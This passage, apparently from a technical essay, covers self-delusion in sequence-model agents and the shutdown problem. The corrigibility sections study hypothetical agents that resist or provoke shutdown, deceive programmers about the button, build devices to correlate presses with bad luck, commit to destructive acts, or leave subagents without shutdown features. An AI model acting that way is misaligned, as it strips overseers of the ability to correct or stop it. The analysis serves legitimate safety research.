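P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right.

Now suppose the model plays the game itself without seeing Θ. It samples one of the two boxes, each with probability 1/2. If it draws box 1 and conditions on this choice, the calculation above applies unchanged, and the model assigns probability 1 to finding a prize. It would do the same if it drew box 2, but it will find the frog half the time.

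In the recordings, Θ is a common cause of the action and the contents of the opened box. Nothing connects Θ to the model's own random draw, so the model should treat the draw as an intervention and leave Θ at its prior probability:

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The example also works with a fallible expert. If the expert picks the right box 80% of the time, conditioning gives 0.8 and intervening still gives 0.5.

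This error is separate from the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. The model applies a correlation between the prize and the *expert's* choice to its own choice, which it makes in a different way, whereas in the smoking lesion the agent's own choice is correlated with the lesion. An evidentialist with accurate statistics about the model's own play would also put the chance of a prize at 1/2.

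If the model can see Θ before it acts, conditioning and intervening agree, because knowing Θ blocks the back-door path.

### The Bayesian control rule

In longer interactions, the agent has to combine many of its own actions with many observations. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, consider a designer who has a list of possible environments and, for each one, an expert policy suited to it. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face. Let m index the pairs of environment and expert, and let h_i be the record before step i. An agent that conditions on everything assigns the pairs the probabilities

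P(m | a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t) ∝ P(m) ∏ P(a_i | m, h_i) P(o_i | m, h_i, a_i)

The first factor in the product asks how likely expert m would have been to take the action. That is a sensible question about an expert's action but not about the agent's own. Treating past actions as interventions removes the factor:

P(m | do(a_1), o_1, …, do(a_t), o_t) ∝ P(m) ∏ P(o_i | m, h_i, a_i)

To choose its next action, the agent draws an m from this distribution and acts as expert m would. Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. The agent still uses its past actions, since the probability of an observation depends on what the agent did, but it learns only from the observations that followed them.

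They derive the rule from a measure of how far the agent's behaviour departs from the right expert's. The measure is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the expert's behaviour using the agent's predictions. When the agent's past actions count as ordinary observations, the first agent above minimises the expected departure. When they count as interventions, only the control rule minimises it.

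Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues compare the two updates on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The agent imitates an expert who knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best to a third, because a loss is a third as likely if it is the best as if it isn't (0.25 / 0.75). But an agent that conditions on its own pull also multiplies the odds by 6 (0.6 / 0.1), because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. The odds therefore double after a loss. After a win they rise 18-fold, so the agent becomes more confident in the arm it pulled whether it wins or loses.

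| Result of pulling an arm | Change in its odds, conditioning | Change in its odds, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Win | × 18 | × 3 |
| Loss | × 2 | × 1/3 |

The paper prints three runs of 20 rounds for each agent. The conditioning agent settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, and in one of them it pulled the same losing arm 19 times and won 5 rewards. The intervening agent chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three of its runs. These runs illustrate the mechanism but provide little quantitative evidence. The 19 pulls are hard to reconcile with the stated set-up, in which an imitator never chooses an arm with a probability above 0.6.

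*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) describes a simulation with two possible environments, each with its own expert. One environment produces the observation 1 with probability 0.6, and its expert outputs the action 1 with probability 0.9. The other environment produces 0 with probability 0.6, and its expert outputs 0 with probability 0.9. A single observation therefore shifts the odds between the environments by a factor of 1.5, while conditioning on one of the agent's own actions shifts them by a factor of 9. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the agent that conditioned on its own actions sometimes settled on the wrong expert, while the agent that used the control rule always settled on the right one.

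The rule doesn't guarantee success in every environment. Ortega and Braun show that an agent may never tell two hypotheses apart if they differ only in situations that its current policy avoids. They prove that the rule converges if the evidence doesn't accumulate too erratically and the agent's experience distinguishes the hypotheses. The rule also imitates experts instead of maximising utility, and Ortega and Braun state that it differs from the usual Bayes-optimal solution to the control problem.

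### Learning the interventional probabilities

Ortega and Braun's agent starts with a causal model, but a neural network trained on sequences usually has only a function from past items to a prediction, with no separate factor for the agent's actions that could be dropped. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, to produce the right predictions. The network predicts the expert's next action and samples an action of its own, which determines what happens next. The expert, who can see the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the network for giving that answer a low probability. Because the network samples its own actions during training without access to the hidden fact, it learns not to treat them as evidence of that fact. Ordinary training is enough for learning from observations.

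Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who is available while the network acts. Recordings can't replace the expert, because if the network chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the network's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues argue that more recordings would not solve this, and that the designer has to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

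The same analysis applies to language models, which often receive a user's text and their own earlier output as a single sequence. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined exchange in which a fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction, and then repeats the guess because it treats its earlier sentence as if someone who knew the menu had written it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model then treats its guess as informed and elaborates on it.

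Both dialogues are hypothetical. They show how the mechanism could produce a confident falsehood, but not how much of the false output of real language models comes from it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations themselves reveal the hidden fact. For example, if the model's input includes the menu, its own earlier sentence adds little evidence about what is on the menu.

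### Conditioning on success

A sequence model can also learn from recordings of people or programs of mixed ability. The designer labels each recording with its return, the total reward it earned, and trains the model to predict actions given the situation and the return. To get good behaviour, the designer specifies a high return, and the model predicts the actions. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, works this way.

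This procedure conditions on an outcome instead of an action, which introduces another error. The return is a common effect of the agent's action and luck, so conditioning on it correlates the two, as with the two coins in the first section. Among recordings with a high return, poor actions appear alongside unusually good luck, and the model copies those actions even though it can't reproduce the luck.

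Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate this with a game that has three actions. A safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. Another losing gamble never pays exactly 1. If the recordings contain each action equally often, then among those that earned exactly 1,

P(safe | return = 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

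A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the safe action would have returned the requested 1. More data can't improve this average, because the calculation assumes that the model has learned the distribution perfectly.

They tested a Decision Transformer on this game and two harder ones. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent fails to defend the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some recordings come from a player that always uses that column, relying on this failure. The third game is a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. They also tested a conventional method that estimates the value of each action, and ESPER, their own fix. The table gives each method's best average return over three training runs. The maximum possible return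 is 1 in every game.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Value-based method | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives that agent's maximum as 0.2, a win rate of 60%. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames made no difference to the return-conditioned agent, as expected from the argument.

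Paster and colleagues also prove when the method works. Given unlimited data and a large enough model, an agent can reliably reach a goal by conditioning on it if and only if

P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, goal reached)

where s_t is the state of the environment at step t. Once the actions are known, news of success must carry no further information about how chance events turned out. This holds automatically in a deterministic environment. Most of the standard tests for these methods were deterministic or nearly so, which helps explain why the fault had gone unnoticed.

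ESPER trains the model to act given the average return of a group of recordings, instead of the return of a single recording. It sorts the recordings into groups, with a penalty for any grouping that would help another network predict chance events, and labels each recording with its group's average. In the gambling game, recordings of the same action can form a group, so the gamble is labeled −2.5 even when it won, and a request for a return of 1 produces only the safe action. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to the settings.

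### Retraining on the agent's own actions

Douglas and colleagues identify a related fault that appears even when the agent can see everything relevant. A model that has learned from mostly incompetent players predicts that its own later moves will be incompetent too, so it avoids plans that require competent play later.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. If the recorded players chose at random, a quarter of those who began with a diamond won, compared with half of those who began with a heart, so a model that conditions on winning begins with a diamond only 1/3 of the time. But after a first diamond, the model would always play two more and win, because that is the only way to win from there. Its first choice therefore relies on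 a 1/4 chance of winning after a diamond, which is correct for the recorded players but wrong for the model. Overall, the model wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, although it could win all of them by always choosing diamonds.

The repair is to let the model play, then retrain it on the recorded games. Each round of conditioning on success multiplies the odds of an opening by its relative success rate. In the second round, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so the odds in favour of a diamond double. The probability of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on towards 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit for finite tasks that end in either success or failure. They also trained Decision Transformers on simple games with synthetic data, and retraining reduced both this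 fault and self-delusion.

Retraining would also help in the two-box game. Half of the model's own games include a frog, so after learning from them it assigns a probability of 1/2 to a prize whichever box it opens. Conditioning then does no harm, because the distribution now describes the agent using it.

Ortega and colleagues warn of the opposite result, that a language model trained on a web full of its own text will only become more confident in its delusions. The two claims are compatible because the retrained game player sees whether each box held a prize, while a language model reading back its own text gets no such check. Douglas and colleagues suggest that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which train a language model on ratings of its own answers, may work partly by supplying the missing feedback. They did not test this on language models.

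Retraining on success maximises the probability of whatever the designer counts as success. If success means exceeding some return, the agent may come to prefer a risky action that is more likely to exceed it over a safer action with a higher average return.

### Evidential and causal planning over time

The imitators above borrowed their statistics from someone else. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents whose model is accurate about their own actions as well as the environment. In their model, a hidden state s influences both what the agent does and what it perceives. With h for the history so far, a for the next action, e for the next percept and π for the agent's plan for the rest of its life, they distinguish

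Action-evidential: P(e | h, a) = Σ_s P(s | h, a) P(e | s, h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, π) = Σ_s P(s | h, π) P(e | s, h, π)

Causal: P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ_s P(s | h) P(e | s, h, a)

Evidential decision theory has two versions because an agent can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence about the hidden state. Causal decision theory has only one version, because intervening on the whole plan gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action. Everitt and colleagues prove this equivalence, which holds because later interventions carry no information about earlier events.

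The three agents behave differently in a variant of the smoking lesion. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects, but petting a kitten is harmless. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten later. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't pay the doctor. The action-evidential agent would also refuse to pet a kitten, but it doesn't yet count that future refusal as evidence that it is healthy, so it pays the doctor. The causal agent pays the doctor and would pet the kitten.

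Planning ahead can also help a causal agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that, before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs because the fine exceeds the $1,000 it would gain from the second box, so the predictor will expect it to take only one. It gets $700,000. Both evidential agents decline the contract, take one box anyway and usually get $1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility agents get by following it, and conclude that neither the causal nor the evidential theory is the final answer.

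All three of these agents treat their *past* actions as evidence about the hidden state. The causal agent intervenes only on the action it is about to take and conditions on it afterwards, whereas the Bayesian control rule permanently discards that evidence. Each treatment suits the case it was designed for. Having just petted a kitten is some evidence of the parasite, because the parasite influences the choice, but a program that has just opened a box at random has learned nothing about the prize.

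A designer who wants the causal version must also decide what belongs in the hidden state s. Everitt and colleagues show that one can move all the uncertainty out of s and into the randomness of the percepts without changing the probability of any action or percept. The evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent makes the same choices as the action-evidential one because only one hidden state is left. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty to represent in the hidden state.

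### AIXI and its joint version

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It considers roughly every environment that a program can describe and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights as percepts arrive and chooses actions to maximise expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove what an agent with unlimited computation would learn.

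AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment. Each hypothesis ν assigns probabilities to percepts given a series of actions, but not to the actions themselves. The agent therefore doesn't need to distinguish conditioning from intervening. It also can't represent itself as part of the world, where other things might affect its computation or predict its choices.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the most direct remedy, which they call joint AIXI. This agent applies one universal distribution to the whole history of actions and percepts. Before it predicts the next percept, it weights each hypothesis by its prior weight times

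ν(a_1 e_1 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1} a_t)

which includes the probability that the hypothesis gave to the agent's actions. This is the factor that the Bayesian control rule drops. A hypothesis that expected the latest action with probability 0.9 gains by a factor of 9 on one that gave it 0.1, before any percept arrives. Wyeth and Hutter accordingly classify joint AIXI as a sequential form of evidential decision theory, close to the action-evidential version.

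They prove that these weights can prevent the agent from learning a very simple environment, where the reward at each step is 1 if the agent outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 0. For some infinite sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct rewards falls to zero, so the predictor never becomes reliably accurate. Ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions. The proof adapts an earlier result about bit sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it.

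No program could produce the damaging sequences, which are chosen specifically to mislead the predictor. Joint AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it might be able to produce them, but nobody has shown that it ever would. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial repair, which is to rescale the agent's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. They can otherwise add up to less, because the universal distribution allows for the history to stop. With rescaling, the agent's predictions converge on the truth in every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments, though this is unproven.

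An agent can also keep hypotheses about the joint history but update their weights only on how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions. The resulting mixture assigns the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either AIXI or joint AIXI assigns them, so it learns the copying environment too. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as giving some weight to both causal and evidential theories while judging them by causal standards.

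Self-prediction is harmless under the stronger assumption that the agent's policy and environment are independent. Self-AIXI, a 2023 design by Elliot Catt and colleagues, is uncertain about both but makes this assumption, so its prior weight for a policy and an environment together is the product of their separate weights. Seeing its own action then changes only the agent's beliefs about its policy, and its predictions of percepts match AIXI's up to a constant factor. However, the agent also starts out certain that its environment contains no Newcomb-style predictor whose behaviour is correlated with its own policy.

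Joint AIXI has a deeper problem. Its own behaviour lies outside the set of hypotheses it considers, so it may never learn to predict its actions correctly, however much it learns. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes the failure to this omission and corrects it with a new set of hypotheses, built using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult it. An earlier design, reflective AIXI, also uses such an oracle to include the agent among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would handle improvements to itself.

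## The shutdown problem and the fault that conditioning introduces

The learning agents in the last section conditioned on the wrong events because of their training. In a well-known attempt to build an agent that accepts shutdown, the designers deliberately gave the agent a utility function containing expectations conditioned on the press of a shutdown button.

An agent that maximises almost any utility function has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by running than by standing idle. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, expects fewer of them if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist even without an instinct for survival. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, and they study shutdown as a crude but simple form of correction. They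 use a shutdown button as a toy model of how to remove a motive that capable agents would otherwise have, and don't expect anyone to install their formulas in a real machine.

It is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button, but harder when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, guarding the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why a special routine for halting doesn't help. If the rest of the program still searches for ways to make paperclips and can edit its own code, it will find that deleting the routine leads to more paperclips. Penalties for deception or for blocking the button don't remove the agent's motive to avoid shutdown, so it would look for methods the penalties don't cover. The utility function itself has to favour shutting down after the button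 is pressed.

### Three steps and five requirements

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent takes a first action a_1, makes an observation o, and takes a second action a_2. Between the two actions, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent learns which from o. Press is the event that o includes a press.

P(o ; a_1) is the probability that the agent observes o after taking a_1. The semicolon marks the agent's action, while any event being conditioned on still follows a vertical bar. The agent may treat its own action as evidence or as an intervention, and the results below hold either way.

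The agent chooses a_1 to maximise the expectation of its utility U(a_1, o, a_2), taking into account how it will later choose a_2. After seeing o, it chooses a_2 to maximise U.

The programmers have two utility functions to build U from. U_N, the normal one, is their first attempt to specify what they want. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have U_S, and admit that this is unrealistic. An agent in the middle of constructing a building could endanger people by letting go of its heavy machinery at once, and dismantling the site safely might take days. Even with U_S in hand, the combined function U has to meet five requirements:

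1. After a press, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five.

### A plain mixture

The obvious combination sets U equal to U_N if nobody presses the button and to U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can give up 1 unit of U_N to lower that probability to 0.1, perhaps by deceiving them, or give up the same amount to raise it to 0.9. Its choice then depends on the value U_S assigns to shutdown.

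| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent a press | Pay to provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent will try to prevent shutdown if it values shutdown too little, and will try to cause it if it values shutdown too much. The second case may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the shutdown button could deliberately do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

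With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the agent loses by influencing the programmers, the narrower this range becomes, until only a value of exactly 10 will do. The programmers are unlikely to know that figure in advance, and it changes as the agent works. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown gains a reason to prevent it after winning a lottery, because it then has more to lose, and a reason to cause it after a serious loss.

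### Utility indifference

Utility indifference replaces the fixed value with a compensation term that the agent recalculates as its prospects change. The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a guard ready to set off explosives that would destroy an AI. A capable AI that meant to turn on its makers would stop the guard first. But suppose its bid for power would fail 1% of the time if it ignored the guard and 2% of the time if it stopped the guard first, because a longer plan has more ways to go wrong. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would choose the shorter plan, and the guard could still destroy it.

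To produce this indifference, Armstrong relies on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the explosives go off. If X = 1, which is nearly certain, they explode. If X = 0, nothing happens. For worlds with X = 1, he replaces the AI's utility u with

v = u − E[u | X = 1, h] + E[u | X = 0, h]

where h is the history of the world up to X. The average utility is now the same whichever way X turns out, so the AI makes the same choices before X whatever the probability of an explosion. It behaves as if the explosives will certainly fail, although it knows that they almost certainly won't.

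The history h matters because compensation based on overall averages would not keep the agent indifferent to X. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two with X = 0 have utilities of 2 and 0, and the two with X = 1 both have a utility of 0. Compensation based on overall averages adds 1 to each world with X = 1, so the average utility is 1 for either value of X. If the agent then learns something that rules out the second world in each pair, the remaining utilities are 2 for X = 0 and 1 for X = 1, and the agent again prefers X = 0. Comparing only worlds with the same history prevents this, because the agent cannot learn anything before X that distinguishes them.

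*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a later version that lets the makers replace the agent's utility function. Their signal travels along a wire, where a random event has a tiny chance of blocking it. If the signal gets through, the agent switches from U_N to U_S, minus the U_S it expected in that case, plus the U_N it would have expected if the signal had been blocked. Armstrong prefers this to making the agent believe that the button will never be pressed, because the effects of planting a false belief in a very capable agent are hard to predict.

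Soares and colleagues adapted the technique to their three-step model, with one important change. They dropped the random event and compared a press directly with no press. Their U is

U_N(a_1, o, a_2) if o is not in Press

U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) if o is in Press

with the compensation term

f(a_1) = E[U_N | not Press; a_1] − E[U_S | Press; a_1]

The first part of f is a bonus that removes the motive to prevent a press, and the second is a penalty that removes the motive to cause one. Since f doesn't depend on a_2, it doesn't affect what the agent does after a press. The agent then maximises U_S, so it shuts down.

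The effect on the first action takes three lines to derive. Given a press, the two U_S terms cancel:

E[U | Press; a_1] = E[U_S | Press; a_1] + f(a_1) = E[U_N | not Press; a_1]

Given no press, U is just U_N:

E[U | not Press; a_1] = E[U_N | not Press; a_1]

The overall expectation is an average of these two equal quantities, so the probability of a press drops out:

E[U; a_1] = E[U_N | not Press; a_1]

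Soares and colleagues use this result to prove their Theorem 4, that the agent always prefers the first action with the higher value of E[U_N | not Press; a_1]. In the earlier example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and acting to prevent or provoke a press is worth 9, so the agent no longer gives up utility merely to change how likely a press is. It acts like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button.

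### The coin and the arm

That certainty gives the agent a new motive. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin, and U_N is 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. To complete the example, suppose the programmers also press the button with probability 0.2, however the coin lands.

| | Watch | Build the arm |
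|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tails, no press | 0.4 | 0 |
| Heads, press | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tails, press | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| P(heads) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(heads given no press) | 0.5 | 1 |
| E[U_N given no press] | 5 | 10 |

The arm doesn't affect the coin, but once it is built, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and building the arm is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent builds the arm, and would do so even if this reduced its payoff by 4.

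The fault is in the bonus, E[U_N | not Press; a_1]. Soares and colleagues describe it as compensation for the utility the agent would have achieved without the press, which is a counterfactual, but the formula uses a conditional expectation. Suppose the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. If the button had stayed unpressed, the coin would still have shown tails and U_N would have been 0. The formula instead averages U_N over the cases in which nobody pressed the button, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those cases. The agent therefore receives a bonus of 10 instead of 0.

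In causal terms, the arm adds an arrow from the coin to the button. The coin is then a common cause of Press and U_N, as air pressure was a common cause of the barometer reading and the storm. Unlike the forecaster, who observed an existing correlation, this agent creates one because its utility function rewards doing so.

The same incentive can lead the agent to prevent a press. If an arm already presses the button on heads, then the absence of a press implies tails, and the agent expects 0. Removing the arm raises this to 5, so the agent removes it. Programmers can have the same effect as the arm. U_N may be wrong, and they might want to stop the agent just when it reaches something that U_N rates very highly. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to change the programmers so that they didn't react that way. After bad luck, it would want them to press the button. If it couldn't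 reach the button itself, it might commit in advance to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that they would shut it down.

### Lottery tickets

An early objection to Armstrong's 2010 proposal used a lottery. A ticket has a 1% chance of a prize worth 99 and otherwise loses 1, so on average it is worth nothing. An agent that is indifferent to its own death could buy the ticket and arrange to die if it loses. It would survive only if it won, so survival is worth 99. Indifference makes death worth 99 too, so the whole plan is worth 99.

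By this calculation, as long as success is possible and a press follows every failure, the plan is worth as much as success itself, however unlikely success is. But the agent must commit itself beforehand, because once it has lost, its compensation no longer depends on what it does, and it has nothing to gain from carrying out the threat.

The objection applies to the 2015 formula but not to the 2010 one. Under Armstrong's rule, if the agent loses the lottery and triggers the detonator, the bonus is calculated from the world where the explosives fail *after the same history*. The agent has lost the lottery there too, so the bonus is −1, and the plan is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0. The lottery result is a common cause of the trigger and the utility, and conditioning on the history blocks the back-door path between them.

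This method needs the random event. In the coin example, the arm always presses the button on tails, so there are no cases of tails without a press from which to calculate a bonus. A wire that occasionally fails provides such cases. The agent must also be unable to influence the failure. If it could arrange for the signal to get through unless its ticket won, a blocked signal would imply a win, and the trick would work again.

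The drawback of this protection is that, before the signal, Armstrong's agent acts as if the wire will block the signal, which almost certainly won't happen. The agent would therefore bet everything it owned on the signal being blocked, and almost certainly lose. Soares and colleagues also warn that Armstrong's version leads an agent to take bad gambles.

### Fixed weights

If the agent's motive comes from changing the probability of a press, another approach is to ignore that probability and give the two utility functions fixed weights. Arbital considers an agent that chooses the action a with the highest value of

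0.75 E[U_N | a, not Press] + 0.25 E[U_S | a, Press]

U_S keeps a quarter of the weight no matter how likely a press becomes. But both expectations still condition on the button's state, and the agent can choose what the button is correlated with.

In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Suppose that both utility functions count an impact as −100 and a miss as 0. Without the commitment, the agent's value is −99. With it, an unpressed button implies a miss and a pressed button implies a hit, so the value is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−100) = −25. The agent acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%, although the chance is still 99%. It would likewise treat a lottery ticket as having a 75% chance of winning if it pressed the button after a loss.

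Fixed weights do at least prevent a cruder mistake. Under a plain mixture, the agent might try to get the button pressed because the asteroid lowers U_S less than it lowers U_N. With fixed weights, making a press more likely doesn't reduce the weight on U_N.

The agent may also press the button after good luck. A comment on *double indifference is better indifference* describes an agent that gives equal weight to the cases where the button is pressed and the cases where it isn't. The agent will receive some amount of resources, with a one-in-ten chance of getting 10. It presses the button only when it gets 10, and so behaves as if this happened half the time. If the whole numbers from 1 to 10 are equally likely and utility equals the amount, the true average is 5.5, but the agent calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Pressing in every case *except* 10 would give the same figure, because the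 best case would still be the only one on its side of the formula.

Restating indifference as a rule about preferences can reintroduce the problem. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers a "weak indifference" condition, under which the agent should prefer one action to another if the first has higher expected utility both given a press and given no press. The condition is meant to keep the agent from giving anything up to change the probability of a press.

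But suppose outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely, and the programmers press the button only after a 0. By giving up 1 unit of utility whatever the outcome, the agent can get them to press after a 5 as well. Moving the 5 from the no-press group to the press group raises the average of both, so even after subtracting the 1, expected utility rises from 0 to 1.5 given a press and from 7.5 to 9 given no press. Under the condition, the agent should therefore make the change, even though it improves none of the outcomes and doubles the chance of a press.

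### The resemblance to evidential decision theory

Soares and colleagues saw a resemblance between evidential decision theory and an agent that commits to pressing the button after bad luck, as if this prevented the bad luck. It also reminded them of Lewis's complaint about managing the news. They suggested that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and left the details to future work.

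The problem resembles Newcomb's problem, but making the agent follow causal decision theory would not be enough to fix it. Suppose the agent treats building the arm as an intervention. The arm still presses the button on tails, so P(heads | not Press; do(arm)) is still 1. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the evidence comes from the button rather than the agent's choice. The utility function itself conditions on the button, which affects causal and evidential agents alike. A repair has to change how the compensation term treats the button.

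### Why the agent won't pay to stay obedient

Utility indifference also violates the fourth requirement, about subagents and successors, and this failure doesn't depend on luck or correlation. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. It can spend a tiny amount of extra time making the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the button, or it can leave that feature out. Leaving it out would be disastrous if somebody pressed the button, and U_S reflects this.

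| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N given no press | 9.99 | 10 |
| Expected U_S given a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Expected U given a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent leaves the feature out to save 0.01. If somebody then presses the button, it loses 1,000 under U_S, but the compensation term has grown enough to cover the loss. Theorem 6 in *Corrigibility* states the general result that if one first action is even slightly better than another under U_N given no press, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is under U_S given a press.

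According to Arbital, a similar fault in an earlier version of the scheme comes from the minus sign in front of U_S. Anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation by the same amount, so the agent behaves as if U_S did not exist. If it can rewrite itself, it has no reason to keep its shutdown function. Armstrong notes that an indifferent agent might even dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials.

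In the machinery example, the button press can be independent of everything else that matters. Conditioning on it and intervening on it then give the same numbers, and the U_S terms cancel either way, so replacing conditioning with intervention does not fix this fault. Soares and colleagues considered it the harder of the two faults to fix, because the balancing that causes it is central to the technique.

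It is unclear whether Armstrong's version avoids this problem. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, write that it does. Yet in his paper from the same year, Armstrong lists two known problems with indifference: the agent might not maintain the machinery for changing its values, and it might build subagents without that machinery. He suggests that a small adjustment might be enough, but doesn't give one.

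The problem is difficult partly because its requirements conflict. A pure U_N maximiser that expects the shutdown button not to be pressed has no use for a working shutdown system, so an agent that maintains one must give up some U_N. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort the agent should spend on maintaining the system, but do not settle on an answer. The amount should have a limit, because otherwise the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

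## Replacing the condition with an intervention or a counterfactual

Soares and colleagues suggested using counterfactual reasoning to remove the incentive to build the arm, but didn't give a formula. Pearl's do-operator can go in more than one place in the agent's calculation, and putting it in the most obvious one removes only half of the arm's advantage.

### The coin and the arm under three repairs

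Soares and colleagues did not work through the coin example using an intervention, so the calculations below are not theirs. For simplicity, suppose that the arm does not itself reduce utility and that the programmers never press the button themselves. As before, U_N is 10 on heads and 0 on tails.

The U_S terms cancel as before, whatever the bonus in the compensation term is, so the agent values its first action at

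E[U; a_1] = P(not Press; a_1) E[U_N | not Press; a_1] + P(Press; a_1) × (average bonus after a press)

If the agent watches, nobody presses the button and the value is 5 in every version. If it builds the arm, the original bonus E[U_N | not Press; a_1] is 10, so the value of building the arm is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

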